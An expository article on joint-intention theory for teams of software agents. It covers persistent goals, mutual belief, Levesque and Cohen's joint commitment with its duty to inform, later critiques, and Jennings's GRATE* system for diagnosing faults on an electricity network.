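# Joint intentions in teams of software agents: how a team shares a commitment, drops it and copes when a member fails

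## Agents, goals and mutual belief

Joint-intention theory explains what it takes for several agents to be committed to a goal as a team, and what each member owes the others when that goal ends. An agent here is a program, robot or person that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. The theory grew out of philosophical work on intention in the 1980s. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) stated it for teams in a formal logic of belief, action and time. One of their main aims was to predict communication, and they derived from a definition of commitment when one member has to tell another something.

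Designers of cooperating programs began using the theory within a few years. Smith and Cohen (1996), in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, used it to define the meaning of the messages that programs send one another. They advised designers to treat the formulas as a specification, since the agents need not manipulate any logic themselves and can run on ordinary code that makes them behave as the formulas require.

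### What it means for a program to believe something

Some readers will object to applying words for states of mind, such as "belief" and "goal", to software. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

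His simplest case was a thermostat, to which he ascribed three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the single goal of having it OK. If the thermostat believes that the temperature is wrong in either direction, it signals the furnace. McCarthy ascribed nothing else to it, not even a belief about whether the heat is on. He granted that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat. He chose the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show what ascribing beliefs and goals involves.

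Describing a program in terms of beliefs and goals is more useful when the program is larger. McCarthy imagined a user who cannot get his program to run on a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. The system may believe that this user does not want to run anything, that his turn has only just ended, or that he has used up his quota. A maintainer can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally. McCarthy argued that such descriptions help even someone who has the complete program text, because the state of a running program is usually hidden, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and the designer probably had something like beliefs and goals in mind when writing the code.

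The first test may let in almost anything. In the *Agents as Intentional Systems* section of their survey of agent research, Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. The description is coherent and fits everything the switch does, but it is pointless because we already have a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and goals. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on how much the observer knows, but this is more a philosophical problem than an engineering one and doesn't undermine the theory of teams.

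An agent in a team needs beliefs about beliefs, which a thermostat lacks. The agent has to keep track of what its partners believe, including what they think it believes. McCarthy remarked in 1979 that the machines people had so far found it useful to build rarely had such beliefs.

### Why an intention is more than a wish

Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that an intention is a distinct kind of state, not reducible to desires and beliefs. In his example, a person wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both. It is reasonable for her to want both but not to intend both. Intentions are typically parts of plans, which people make to coordinate their own actions over time and to coordinate with others. A plan can serve this purpose only if the whole plan could be carried out given what the planner believes, a requirement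 that desires don't have to meet.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, brought the idea to the design of software. They started from the fact that reasoning takes time, and that the world may change while an agent is still weighing its options. Plans save some of that time. Once an agent has planned to attend a meeting, it can work on how to get there, ignore options that would make it miss the meeting, and plan the rest of its day on the assumption that it will attend. In the design they sketched, a filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans and discards incompatible ones before the agent spends time deliberating about them. A second mechanism can override the filter when something important turns up, so that the agent can revise its plans. The sensitivity of this override has to be set carefully, because an agent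 that reconsiders at every surprise saves no time by planning, and one that hardly ever reconsiders will fail to react when events depart seriously from what it expected.

So an agent holds on to an intention, but not unconditionally, and a formal theory has to specify when the agent can drop it. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop that goal. Wooldridge and Jennings, in the part of their survey headed *Cohen and Levesque*, list seven properties, following Bratman, that this theory was meant to capture. Two of them matter a good deal for teams: agents track whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to try again after a failure, and they believe that what they intend is possible.

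### The persistent goal

The basic unit of commitment is the persistent goal, a goal that one agent keeps until it believes the goal achieved, impossible or irrelevant. Levesque and colleagues wrote it like this:

```
(PGOAL x p q)  =  (BEL x ¬p)
               ∧  (GOAL x ◇p)
               ∧  (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
                         (GOAL x ◇p))
```

Here *x* is the agent, *p* is the state of affairs it wants, and *q* is its reason for wanting *p*, also called the irrelevance condition. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later time, and □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on.

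Take a booking program whose user, Ana, is due to give a talk in Vienna. Let *p* be "Ana has a berth on Friday's night train" and *q* be "Ana is giving the talk". By the first clause, the program believes that Ana does not yet have a berth; nobody can be committed to bringing about what they think is already so. The second clause gives the program the goal that she should have one at some point. The third supplies the persistence. UNTIL takes two arguments, and the second must stay true at least until the first becomes true, so the program has to keep the goal until it comes to hold one of three beliefs:

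- *Achieved.* The railway's confirmation arrives, and the program now believes *p*.
- *Impossible.* The railway withdraws Friday's train. The program believes that *p* will never be true.
- *Irrelevant.* The organisers cancel the talk. Berths are still on sale and Ana still has none, but the program believes that *q* is false.

If a booking page times out or a more interesting request arrives, the program should keep its goal and try again, because neither event is one of the listed reasons for dropping it.

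The three exits work slightly differently. Once the program believes Ana has her berth, it no longer satisfies the first clause, so its persistent goal is over by definition. If it believes the train has been withdrawn, it must drop the goal because the logic assumes that an agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs, and so an agent cannot aim at what it thinks will never happen. If it believes the talk has been cancelled, and therefore that *q* is false, it can drop the goal under the third clause, but nothing in the formula requires it to stop looking for a berth.

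Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, called an agent with only the first two exits "fanatically" committed, and described the commitment of an agent that also has the third as "relativized". The reason, *q*, is very often another goal. The program is trying to get the berth so that Ana will be in Vienna on Saturday, and if it gives up that larger goal it can give up the smaller one too.

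All three exits depend on what the agent believes, even if the belief is false. If the railway sends Ana another passenger's confirmation, the program will drop its goal even though she has no berth. If her own confirmation lands in a spam folder, the program will keep trying to book a berth she already has. For a single agent, these are ordinary errors, and better information can correct them.

Levesque and colleagues then defined an intention to do an action as a persistent goal of having done the action while the agent believed throughout that it was doing it. A program that books Ana's berth by accident while testing a payment form has not carried out an intention to book it.

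### Mutual belief and its levels

When several agents share a goal, what each believes about the others' beliefs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines common knowledge in steps, and the same steps work for belief. At the first level, everyone in the group believes *p*. At the second, everyone believes that everyone believes *p*. Each further level adds another "everyone believes that" to the front. The group has *mutual belief* in *p*, also called common belief, when all of these infinitely many levels hold. Levesque and colleagues write this as (MB x y p) for two agents, x and y.

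Lower levels of mutual belief can hold without the higher ones. Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, have to take a crate across a bridge, and each separately reads a notice that the bridge is closed. Both now believe it, so the first level holds. But neither knows that the other has seen the notice, so the second level fails. If A then sees B reading the notice and B sees A reading it, each without realising that the other was watching, each believes that they both believe the bridge is closed, so the second level holds. The third still fails, because A thinks B believes that A doesn't know about the closure, and B thinks the same about A. If A then tells B about the closure face to face, and both can see that B has understood, all the levels hold at once.

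These upper levels of belief can change what people do, as a puzzle in the encyclopedia shows, here reduced to two people. Two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that at least one face is messy. Neither can tell whether the other knows this, because if her own face were clean, the other would see only a clean face. Then the cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. At the first ring neither moves. Each now reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have realized at once that the sauce was on hers and wiped it off. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Both diners already knew that at least one face was messy, but the cook's public announcement gave them the upper levels of belief they had lacked.

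An obvious objection is that no finite mind or machine can hold infinitely many beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) contains the first full analysis of the subject, answered it by referring to *reasons* to believe instead of beliefs that anyone actually holds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his account, a finite basis is enough: an event that everyone has reason to believe took place, that gives everyone reason to think the others noticed it too, and from which everyone can infer *p*. If the members also know that they reason alike, the endless series follows from that event. Lewis called the result "common knowledge" but later regretted the term, because his analysis doesn't guarantee that what the group believes is true. A separate difficulty is whether messages sent over an unreliable channel can ever supply such a basis.

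### Teamwork, coordination and roles

Mutual belief is not enough to make a group a team. Drivers on a busy road all believe that red means stop, and they count on one another to believe it. They act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate their actions. Levesque and colleagues used ordinary traffic as their example of coordination without teamwork, and contrasted it with a convoy of drivers who have decided to go somewhere together. The two could look identical from the air for many miles, but the drivers care about different things. A motorist in traffic wants to reach her own destination, and it does not concern her if the car ahead turns off. Members of a convoy care about how the whole journey is going, including the other drivers' parts in it.

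Smith and Cohen set a still stricter standard for what counts as a team. Agents may share a goal, coordinate their actions and even help each other without being a team, because a team has to hold together through adverse conditions, its members' private doubts and breakdowns in communication. In the theory, that cohesion comes from a joint commitment, a goal that the members hold as a team.

Most joint actions divide into parts. A *role* is the part of a team's activity assigned to one member or subteam. For example, one driver leads and the other follows, or each mover takes one end of a piano. In the notation of Levesque and colleagues, a joint action might be a part for *x* followed by a part for *y*, or both parts done at once. Both agents are committed to the whole action, so neither will knowingly make the other's part impossible. If one agent has done her part but sees the other struggling,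 she will want to repeat her own part so that the whole action succeeds.

A team's joint commitment to an action does not imply that each agent is committed to her own role in isolation. Lifting one end of a piano achieves nothing unless someone lifts the other, and a mover who discovers that her partner cannot lift may reasonably refuse to lift too, even if she is able to. She does her part for the sake of the team's action, so her reason for doing it depends on facts about her partner that she may learn late.

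The booking program works alone, so when it comes to believe that the train is gone, it can drop its goal without affecting any other agent. The two robots carrying the crate depend on each other. Suppose A alone hears over the radio that the warehouse has burned down and there is nowhere left to deliver the crate. A can no longer have the delivery as a goal, but B is still looking for another way across the river and counting on A to carry one end. The team therefore needs a rule for what a member must do when it alone learns that the team's goal has ended.

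## Two cars in a convoy: how a joint commitment is defined and how it ends

Levesque and colleagues worked out such a rule by asking what goes wrong in a convoy whose drivers have only ordinary individual intentions. Driver A is leading driver B home, and both intend this to continue until B knows the rest of the way. Each will do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe all of this. At the time, the philosophers Tuomela and Miller and the computer scientists Grosz and Sidner understood joint intention in roughly this way.

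The arrangement fails if either driver privately learns that the goal is impossible or already achieved. Suppose A realises that she was mistaken and doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent cannot keep a goal it believes impossible, so she gives up leading him. Nothing in their agreement stops her from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. If B instead recognises his own neighbourhood, he has what he wanted and can pull over to enjoy the scenery without caring what A thinks.

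Considerate drivers would not behave like this. But the convoy can break up even if both drivers are considerate and neither makes any such discovery, because each knows that the other might. When A takes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that she can no longer lead him, and make other plans for getting home. When B stops with engine trouble, A may wrongly conclude that he now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A is ready to stop whenever B stops, if B doesn't know this, he will hesitate to pull over with a failing engine in case she thinks he no longer needs her. The same doubt can arise at every higher level of the drivers' beliefs about what the other believes.

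People also expect the drivers in a convoy to keep each other in sight, A to signal when it is time to start, and B to signal when he knows his way. Until B signals, A should assume that B is still following. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition that implied this behaviour, so that the drivers would not have to agree on each item separately.

### Putting mutual belief in place of belief

A single agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal achieved, impossible or irrelevant. The simplest way to extend this to two agents is to treat the pair as one agent and write "mutual belief" wherever the individual definition has "belief":

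```
First attempt:
(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p)
               ∧  (MG x y p)
               ∧  (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
                         (MG x y p))
```

JPG stands for "joint persistent goal", the papers' name for a joint commitment. The mutual goal (MG x y p) means that x and y mutually believe that each has the goal that *p* be true at some point.

Levesque and colleagues thank the computer scientist Henry Kautz for observing that this definition fails when one member learns something privately. Suppose x alone comes to believe that *p* is impossible. She has to drop the goal at once, and she knows she has dropped it, so she and y no longer mutually believe that both have the goal, and the mutual goal has ended. But the last clause requires the mutual goal to continue until x and y *mutually* believe that *p* is true, impossible or irrelevant, and y does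 not yet believe any of these. An UNTIL formula describes the whole course of events from the moment it applies, so the early end of the mutual goal makes the clause false from the start. So x and y never had a joint commitment, and only teams whose members never make such a discovery privately could satisfy the definition.

Letting the members drop the goal as soon as they stop mutually believing that it is achievable would not fix this, because any uncertainty about the other driver would then end the agreement, and the convoy would again break up at the first unexpected turn.

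A single agent that believes its goal is impossible knows by introspection that it believes this, so it can give the goal up. When one member of a team discovers that the team's goal is impossible, the team should give it up too, but the other members may not know what that member has found. Levesque and colleagues therefore gave the member who makes the discovery a new goal of making it known to the whole team.

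### The weak goal

They called the resulting state a weak goal. Member x has a weak goal *p* with respect to member y under this condition:

```
(WG x y p)  =  [¬(BEL x p)   ∧  (GOAL x ◇p)]
            ∨  [(BEL x p)    ∧  (GOAL x ◇(MB x y p))]
            ∨  [(BEL x □¬p)  ∧  (GOAL x ◇(MB x y □¬p))]
```

The three lines are mutually exclusive:

- *Still pursuing.* x does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
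- *Achieved and telling.* x believes that *p* is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
- *Impossible and telling.* x believes that *p* will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

The two robots with the crate both have the delivery as a weak goal, but in different ways. Robot A has heard that the warehouse burned down, so it now believes the delivery is impossible and aims to tell robot B, which is still pursuing the delivery.

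In the final definition, a weak mutual goal, WMG, replaces the mutual goal in the last clause:

```
(JPG x y p q)  =  (MB x y ¬p)
               ∧  (MG x y p)
               ∧  (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)]
                         (WMG x y p))

(WMG x y p)    =  (MB x y (WG x y p) ∧ (WG y x p))
```

The first clause requires x and y to mutually believe that *p* is not yet true. The second requires full goals, so when the commitment begins they must mutually believe that both of them actually want *p*. After that the weak goal applies, and each can assume only that the other is either still working on *p* or has found out how it ended and intends to say so.

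This weaker assumption remains true when one member makes a private discovery. If x learns that *p* is impossible and sets about telling y, y is still right to believe that x has a weak goal, although y does not know which of the three states x is in. The first attempt, which used a full mutual goal, failed in this case.

Under the UNTIL clause, the members keep their weak goals until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the reason *q* no longer holds. A member's private belief is not enough, however well founded. The clause has no deadline, so if the members never reach one of these mutual beliefs, their weak goals last forever. Levesque and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the team can always reach the correct mutual belief, but that assumption is doubtful when the communication channel is unreliable.

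### What follows from the definition

They then stated five theorems. In plain words:

- *Theorem 1.* If x and y are the same agent, a joint commitment is the same thing as an individual persistent goal.
- *Theorem 2.* If x and y are jointly committed to *p*, each of them has *p* as a persistent goal.
- *Theorem 3.* If x and y are jointly committed to *p* and x privately comes to believe that *p* is impossible, x acquires a persistent goal of making this mutually believed.
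- *Theorem 4.* The same holds if x privately comes to believe that *p* is true.
- *Theorem 5.* If A and B are jointly committed to the convoy and B comes to know his way home, B acquires a persistent goal of making it mutually believed that he knows it.

Theorem 2 bears on a puzzle raised by the philosopher John Searle. If joint intentions are more than a sum of individual ones, yet only individuals act, where do their individual intentions come from? In this theory they follow from the joint commitment. Suppose that at some later moment x believes neither that *p* is true nor that it is impossible. Then x and y cannot mutually believe either, so x's weak goal must still be in force. Since x has nothing to report to y, the weak goal can only be in its "still pursuing" form, which is an ordinary goal. So x must keep pursuing *p* until she comes to believe that it is true or impossible, even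 if she suspects that y has dropped it or that y suspects her of having done so.

Theorem 3 contains the rule that the robots needed, and its derivation takes four steps.

1. x privately comes to believe that *p* is impossible. Her goals must be consistent with her beliefs, so she drops *p*.
2. By Theorem 2, a joint commitment requires each member to have *p* as a persistent goal. x no longer has it, so the joint commitment ceases at once.
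3. The UNTIL clause was part of what was true when the commitment began, and it covers the future as well. It keeps x's weak goal in force until she and y share one of the three mutual beliefs, and so far they share none.
4. x believes that *p* will never be true, which rules out "still pursuing" and "achieved and telling". The only way left for her to have the weak goal is to want the impossibility of *p* to be mutually believed, and she must go on wanting this until it is.

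So the joint commitment ends immediately, but x still has a duty to inform y, who does not yet know this and keeps working on *p*. The proof also requires that x will not later change her mind about *p* being impossible.

Levesque and colleagues drew two conclusions. First, the theory predicts communication, since agents who are not in the same place usually have to exchange messages to reach mutual belief. They saw the same requirement in contracts, where each party must do what it agreed to do and also be ready to show the other party that it is done. That is why contracts usually name concrete deliverables, and why a contract that obliged someone merely to think about something would be strange. Second, a member can rely on the others to work on the goal at first and later, if necessary, to report its status. She doesn't have to keep checking that they are still working, which matters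 because in many natural cases one partner loses track of what the other is doing.

### The convoy again

To apply the theorems to the two drivers, Levesque and colleagues wrote the convoy as a loop: while B does not know his way home, A leads and B follows. The loop ends exactly when B knows the way, so for B, knowing the way is equivalent to knowing that the convoy is finished. Theorem 5 is then a case of Theorem 4. Once B knows the way, he cannot just pull over. He remains committed to making it mutually believed that he knows the way, and might do this by flashing his headlights. Likewise, if A discovers that she doesn't know where B lives, then by Theorem 3 she has a persistent goal of letting him know.

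The joint commitment also prevents most of the misunderstandings. When A turns off unexpectedly, B can reason that she would be trying to tell him if she had given up, and that merely suspecting she has would not release him from the goal anyway, so he follows her. When B stops with engine trouble, A has had no signal that he knows his way, so she is still committed to leading him and has reason to stop too. Because A and B mutually believe that they each have the weak goals, B can count on this and pull over without worrying how A will interpret it.

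A can still form a false belief under this definition. She may see B stop and become quite sure that he knows the way. She then believes the goal has been achieved, and by Theorem 4 she has to make that mutually believed before she is free to leave. If she turns back to say goodbye, B can tell her about the engine. The duty to inform thus gives a partner the chance to correct a false belief that would lead a lone agent to drop its goal or pursue it in vain. The proofs do not cover A's change of mind, since they assume that she keeps her belief, but the behaviour they predict makes the correction possible.

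Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, a set of notes on a follow-up paper, found the ideas valid but could not see how they went beyond what people ordinarily understand by acting together, and thought the formulas were too far from any real implementation. The 1990 paper contains no implementation, but Kautz's observation is some evidence that the logic adds to the ordinary understanding. "The team keeps its goal until everyone knows it is over" sounds like a fair description of a committed team, and it took a formal version to show that no team could satisfy it once a member had learned something alone.

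### Joint intention

A joint commitment can concern any state of affairs, including one that comes about while nobody is paying attention. For acting together, Levesque and colleagues defined a narrower notion, *joint intention*:

```
aware         =  (UNTIL (DONE x y a) (MB x y (DOING x y a)))

(JI x y a q)  =  (JPG x y (DONE x y aware?; a)
                      q)
```

Here *a* is an action for the two agents to do together. The first line defines *aware* as their mutual belief, lasting until *a* is done, that they are doing it. The question mark makes *aware* a condition that must hold when the action begins. The whole expression is a joint commitment to having done *a* while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. Suppose heavy rain hides B's headlights from A, and she no longer believes that he is there. She is still leading and he is still following, but by this definition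 they are no longer doing what they jointly intended, even if B gets home.

The drivers' other habits come from this requirement. They need a signal at the start so that both believe the action has begun, and they need to keep each other in sight so that the belief lasts. Levesque and colleagues explained conversational remarks such as "ready" and "uh-huh" in the same way, as attempts to set up a mutual belief or stop it from fading. When partners take turns, each must also make sure the other knows when a turn has come.

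Theorem 2 also explains why a joint intention does not commit any member to doing her part alone, as with the two piano movers. Under the theorem, A has a persistent goal that she and B complete the convoy together, and driving to B's house by herself would do nothing for that goal. Acting alone can also be harmful, as when two armies can win only if they attack together. Each member's plans therefore have to include both her own actions and her partner's, even though only her own intentions lead her to act.

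### When the reason for the goal has gone

The 1990 definition of a weak goal doesn't cover a member who privately learns that the goal has become irrelevant. Suppose A is leading B home because a plumber is due at six, so *q* is "the plumber is coming". The plumber then phones B to cancel, and B now believes that *q* is false. He doesn't believe that the convoy has achieved its goal or that it never will, so neither of the "telling" states applies to him. To keep his weak goal, he must go on pursuing the convoy until he and A mutually believe that the plumber isn't coming, but the definition doesn't give him the goal of creating that mutual belief.

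Later versions fill the gap. Smith and Cohen, who credit the idea to Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, added a fourth line to the weak goal:

```
            ∨  [(BEL x ¬q)  ∧  (GOAL x ◇(MB x y ¬q))]
```

With this line B can stop pursuing the convoy as soon as the plumber cancels, provided that he aims to make the cancellation mutually believed. The duty to tell is slightly looser than in the other cases. An agent that believes *p* is impossible has to tell because it cannot go on pursuing *p*, but if it believes only that *q* is false, it can keep pursuing *p* and satisfy the "still pursuing" line without telling anybody. If B decided that he would like to be home anyway, he could keep following, and the formula would not require him to mention the plumber.

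A team can also use the irrelevance condition as a general way out, by writing into *q* at the outset any reason for leaving that it foresees. Levesque and colleagues suggested that *q* could be false once a fixed date had passed, or once the members had a disagreement they could not resolve. If both members then mutually believe that *q* is false, they have in effect agreed to dissolve the commitment, whatever the status of *p*.

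### Carrying on under suspicion

Suppose that B has followed A for an hour and begins to suspect that she is lost and looking for a place to stop and tell him so. The definition requires him to keep following. Levesque and colleagues admitted that this may seem counterintuitive, but gave two reasons why it is rational. First, B knows that A will eventually tell him if the goal is futile, so he won't keep wasting effort indefinitely. Second, if members quit whenever they became suspicious, the joint activity would break down. They compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does.

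The comparison shows why the pair should want such a rule better than it shows why B should keep to it. Two drivers who both persist do better than two who both quit, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gains by defecting alone. B's own reason to persist has to come from his confidence that A will report. If she will, he risks wasting only the driving he does between her discovery and her message. How much that matters depends on the task and on how quickly and easily A can get a message through. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* likewise presents joint activity as an exchange in which the agent accepts some overhead and expects in return to share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

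A joint commitment fails if B suspects that A never meant to lead him home, because they then don't mutually believe that both have the goal, as the second clause of the definition requires. B may still suspect that A has learned something about the goal and not yet told him, since a weak goal allows for that. The commitment also fails if B trusts A completely but A believes that he distrusts her. Levesque and colleagues applied this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. If suspicion remains at any level, the parties have no joint commitment, and the treaty will not hold up well in difficult situations. The theory specifies what a suspicious party would need to find out, but it gives no method for telling real commitment from deception.

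### A duty or a prediction

The formulas contain no operator for duty, and an UNTIL formula describes what will happen, not what A owes B. Suppose A finds that she doesn't know where B lives and drives off without telling him. She isn't pursuing the goal or trying to tell him, so she no longer has a weak goal of any kind, although she and B have reached no mutual belief. The UNTIL clause is therefore false, and by the reasoning that Kautz applied to the first attempt, it was false from the beginning. A and B therefore never had a joint commitment for A to break, and B was mistaken in thinking they did.

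Smith and Cohen ran into this problem when they analysed a standard model of conversation in which one agent accepts a task from another and later reneges. They treated the agent's announcement that it was reneging as the end of the joint commitment, but conceded in a footnote that this "is not quite true". They wanted to describe the commitment as "violated", but their model could only describe it as never having existed. They said they were researching a fix. The gap is awkward for a theory that Levesque and colleagues had offered as a basis for formalising contracts, because people want contracts largely for the recourse they give when the other side breaks them.

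The definition of an individual persistent goal already has a problem, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh raised in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991). In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Going to Mars is still possible, and Joe still has his original reason, which is to go down in history as a pioneer. None of the permitted reasons for dropping a goal applies, so by the definition Joe never had the persistent goal. Singh also objected to loosening the definition so that agents can drop goals that have become too demanding. He argued that this reduces to the advice to intend something only as long as it is useful, and that an agent that has to check this at every moment gets no benefit from having intentions. He proposed instead to give each commitment a size, measured by the effort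 the agent is willing to spend. The agent would reconsider only when it had spent well over that amount or run out of safe ways to try that take little effort.

Singh followed this in 1992 with a more technical critique of Cohen and Levesque's theory of individual intention. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, published a reply that accepted his three main objections and tried to repair the theory:

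- Under certain conditions, one of the theorems guarantees that whatever an agent persistently wants will come about, even if the agent does nothing. Singh's example was a persistent goal that the German chancellor Helmut Kohl should be on top of Mount Everest. Creel and colleagues added an assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever.
- An agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires it to believe that the thing is not yet done. Creel and colleagues tied each intention to an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings the axe again wants a deeper cut than the last one.
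- An agent cannot hold two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how it will interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues separated a weak intention for the future, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one for the action that the agent is about to take.

The objection about repetition also applies to teams, since a joint intention too begins with the belief that the action is not yet done. Two movers who have just lifted a piano could not, at that moment, jointly intend to lift it again. An expected outcome would presumably help them as it helps the lumberjack. But this repair does not change Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, so it does not address the problem of a member who leaves without telling the others.

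Singh responded to that problem by defining a commitment as a relation between agents rather than a mental state. In *The Intentions of Teams* (1998), a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring something about, usually within a team that forms the commitment's context. The debtor can discharge or cancel the commitment, and the creditor or the team can release the debtor. Singh later argued, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, that such a commitment holds whatever the parties believe. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera and it never arrives, Alessia can file a complaint even if she doubted all along that Bianca meant it. If the commitment were a mutual belief, Alessia's doubt would already have ended it, and so would a doubt at the hundredth level of belief about belief. Margaret Gilbert's philosophical account, in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, also includes obligations, and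 requires the others' concurrence before anyone leaves early.

On Singh's account, B has a grievance against A but less reason to expect that she will stop and tell him. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. A party's obligations are therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Levesque and colleagues, by contrast, could derive A's message to B from A's state of mind.

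Smith and Cohen's advice to read the formulas as a specification partly closes the gap for someone building a team of programs. If the designer requires every program to follow the definition of joint commitment, a program that drops the team's goal without telling the others has a fault that the designer can look for and correct. This works as long as one designer is responsible for all the programs. Singh was concerned with systems whose agents belong to different owners. In such systems, nobody can inspect or guarantee what every agent believes and wants, and the parties need commitments that they can observe from outside.

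## Fault diagnosis on an electricity network: joint intentions in GRATE*

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) applied joint commitment to a group of programs controlled by a single designer. Their task was to diagnose faults on a high-voltage electricity network in northern Spain.

The network belonged to Iberdrola, then Spain's largest electricity utility by market share. Its control room covered 120 substations and 300 lines, and received the status of 20,000 breakers, switches and relays at least every ten seconds. After a large disturbance, three or more engineers typically shared the work of finding the fault and restoring supply, each using a different piece of software. Iberdrola had installed these expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) at different times, and wanted them to share information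 directly. Jennings worked with simulated versions of three of them:

- The *monitor* (Control System Interface, or CSI) reads messages from the network and detects faults.
- The *diagnoser* (Alarm Analysis Agent, or AAA) locates the individual element at fault.
- The *blackout identifier* (Blackout Area Identifier, or BAI) works out which elements are out of service.

When the monitor detects a fault, the diagnoser quickly draws up a rough list of elements that might have caused it, then checks them with a slow, thorough procedure. Meanwhile, the blackout identifier works out the blackout area. The faulty element should lie inside this area, so the diagnoser can strike everything else off its list and save time. The monitor keeps watching the network in case the fault turns out to be transient, or the network changes so much that the diagnosis no longer applies.

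Each agent has only part of the information. Only the monitor can detect that a fault was transient, and only the diagnoser can detect that it has received too few alarm messages to find the cause.

### What went wrong in GRATE

Jennings's first system, GRATE (Generic Rules and Agent model Testbed Environment), gave each agent general rules for cooperating. For example, an agent sent information it had produced to any colleague it believed could use it, and asked for help with tasks it could not do itself.

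These rules worked until something unexpected happened. If the monitor realised that there was no fault, the other two agents went on trying to diagnose it. Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* also describes agents that dropped a colleague's request when a more important task arose, without telling the colleague, and agents that waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned.

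A designer could fix such failures one at a time, for example by recording that the diagnoser and the blackout identifier should be told when a fault disappears, but would have to foresee every case. Jennings thought the underlying problem was that the agents did not form explicit teams and each acted by itself until a message arrived. He wanted the monitor to recognise a transient fault as one case of a team losing the reason for its work, and to tell the other agents because of that.

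### Commitment to a goal and to a plan

Jennings built on joint persistent goals, but argued that a shared goal is not enough for joint action. A government and its national bank might both want to lower inflation in a coordinated way, and each might know that the other does, but if they can never agree on a plan, they will never act jointly. His model, *joint responsibility*, therefore adds a commitment to a common plan. The members don't need to have the plan when they start, and they can change it later, but they must mutually believe that they need one and will be able to agree on it.

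He kept the two commitments separate because they end differently. When a team drops its goal, its work on that goal is over, but when only a plan fails, the goal may still be worth pursuing, and the team can retry the plan, change the timetable or look for another plan. If the agents treated every failure alike, they might abandon a diagnosis because one result was late, or keep making new plans to locate a fault that didn't exist.

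The table lists the conditions for dropping each commitment. The examples are Jennings's, except for the one about a blackout area that is already known.

| Commitment | Condition for dropping it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The team has achieved it | The diagnoser has found the faulty elements |
| Goal | The team can never achieve it | The diagnoser is not receiving enough alarm messages, and no other agent can locate the fault |
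| Goal | The reason for it has gone | The monitor finds that the fault was transient |
| Plan | The result of a step is already available | The blackout area is already known |
| Plan | Following the plan will not achieve the goal (*invalid*) | The network has changed so much that the agents' models of it are wrong |
| Plan | Nobody can carry out one of the steps (*unattainable*) | The monitor no longer receives data from the network |
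| Plan | An agent has not carried out a step as agreed (*violated*) | Another task has distracted the blackout identifier, which misses its agreed time |

The commitment of a single member x to the plan is defined formally in Jennings, in *Towards a Cooperation Knowledge Level For Collaborative Problem Solving*. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
WHILE  ¬DROP(x, plan)
DO     x believes that it will perform its part of the plan, and performs it
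WHEN   (GOAL x (MB team DROP(x, plan)))
```

DROP(x, plan) becomes true when x believes that one of the four plan conditions holds, or that a teammate has found that one does. Until then, x does its part. It then stops and aims to establish a mutual belief that it has grounds for dropping the plan. It must also tell the others what those grounds are, so that they can decide whether to repair or replace the plan.

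This makes a plan easier to drop than a goal. In the convoy, B had to keep following even if he suspected that A had given up. But an agent that believes a teammate has found a problem with the plan can drop the plan at once, because the team still has its goal and can make another.

Jennings's formula for a violated plan is too broad, however, because it is true of every plan until the team finishes it. Taken literally, it would let every agent drop the plan at the start. His example of the late blackout area shows that he meant a step not done at its agreed time, and his program treats violations this way.

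Joint responsibility also requires the members to mutually believe that each of them is able and willing to contribute, either by doing something useful or by deliberately refraining from something that would disrupt the plan. Jennings excluded agents that would not contribute for a practical reason, since each extra member adds to the work of coordination.

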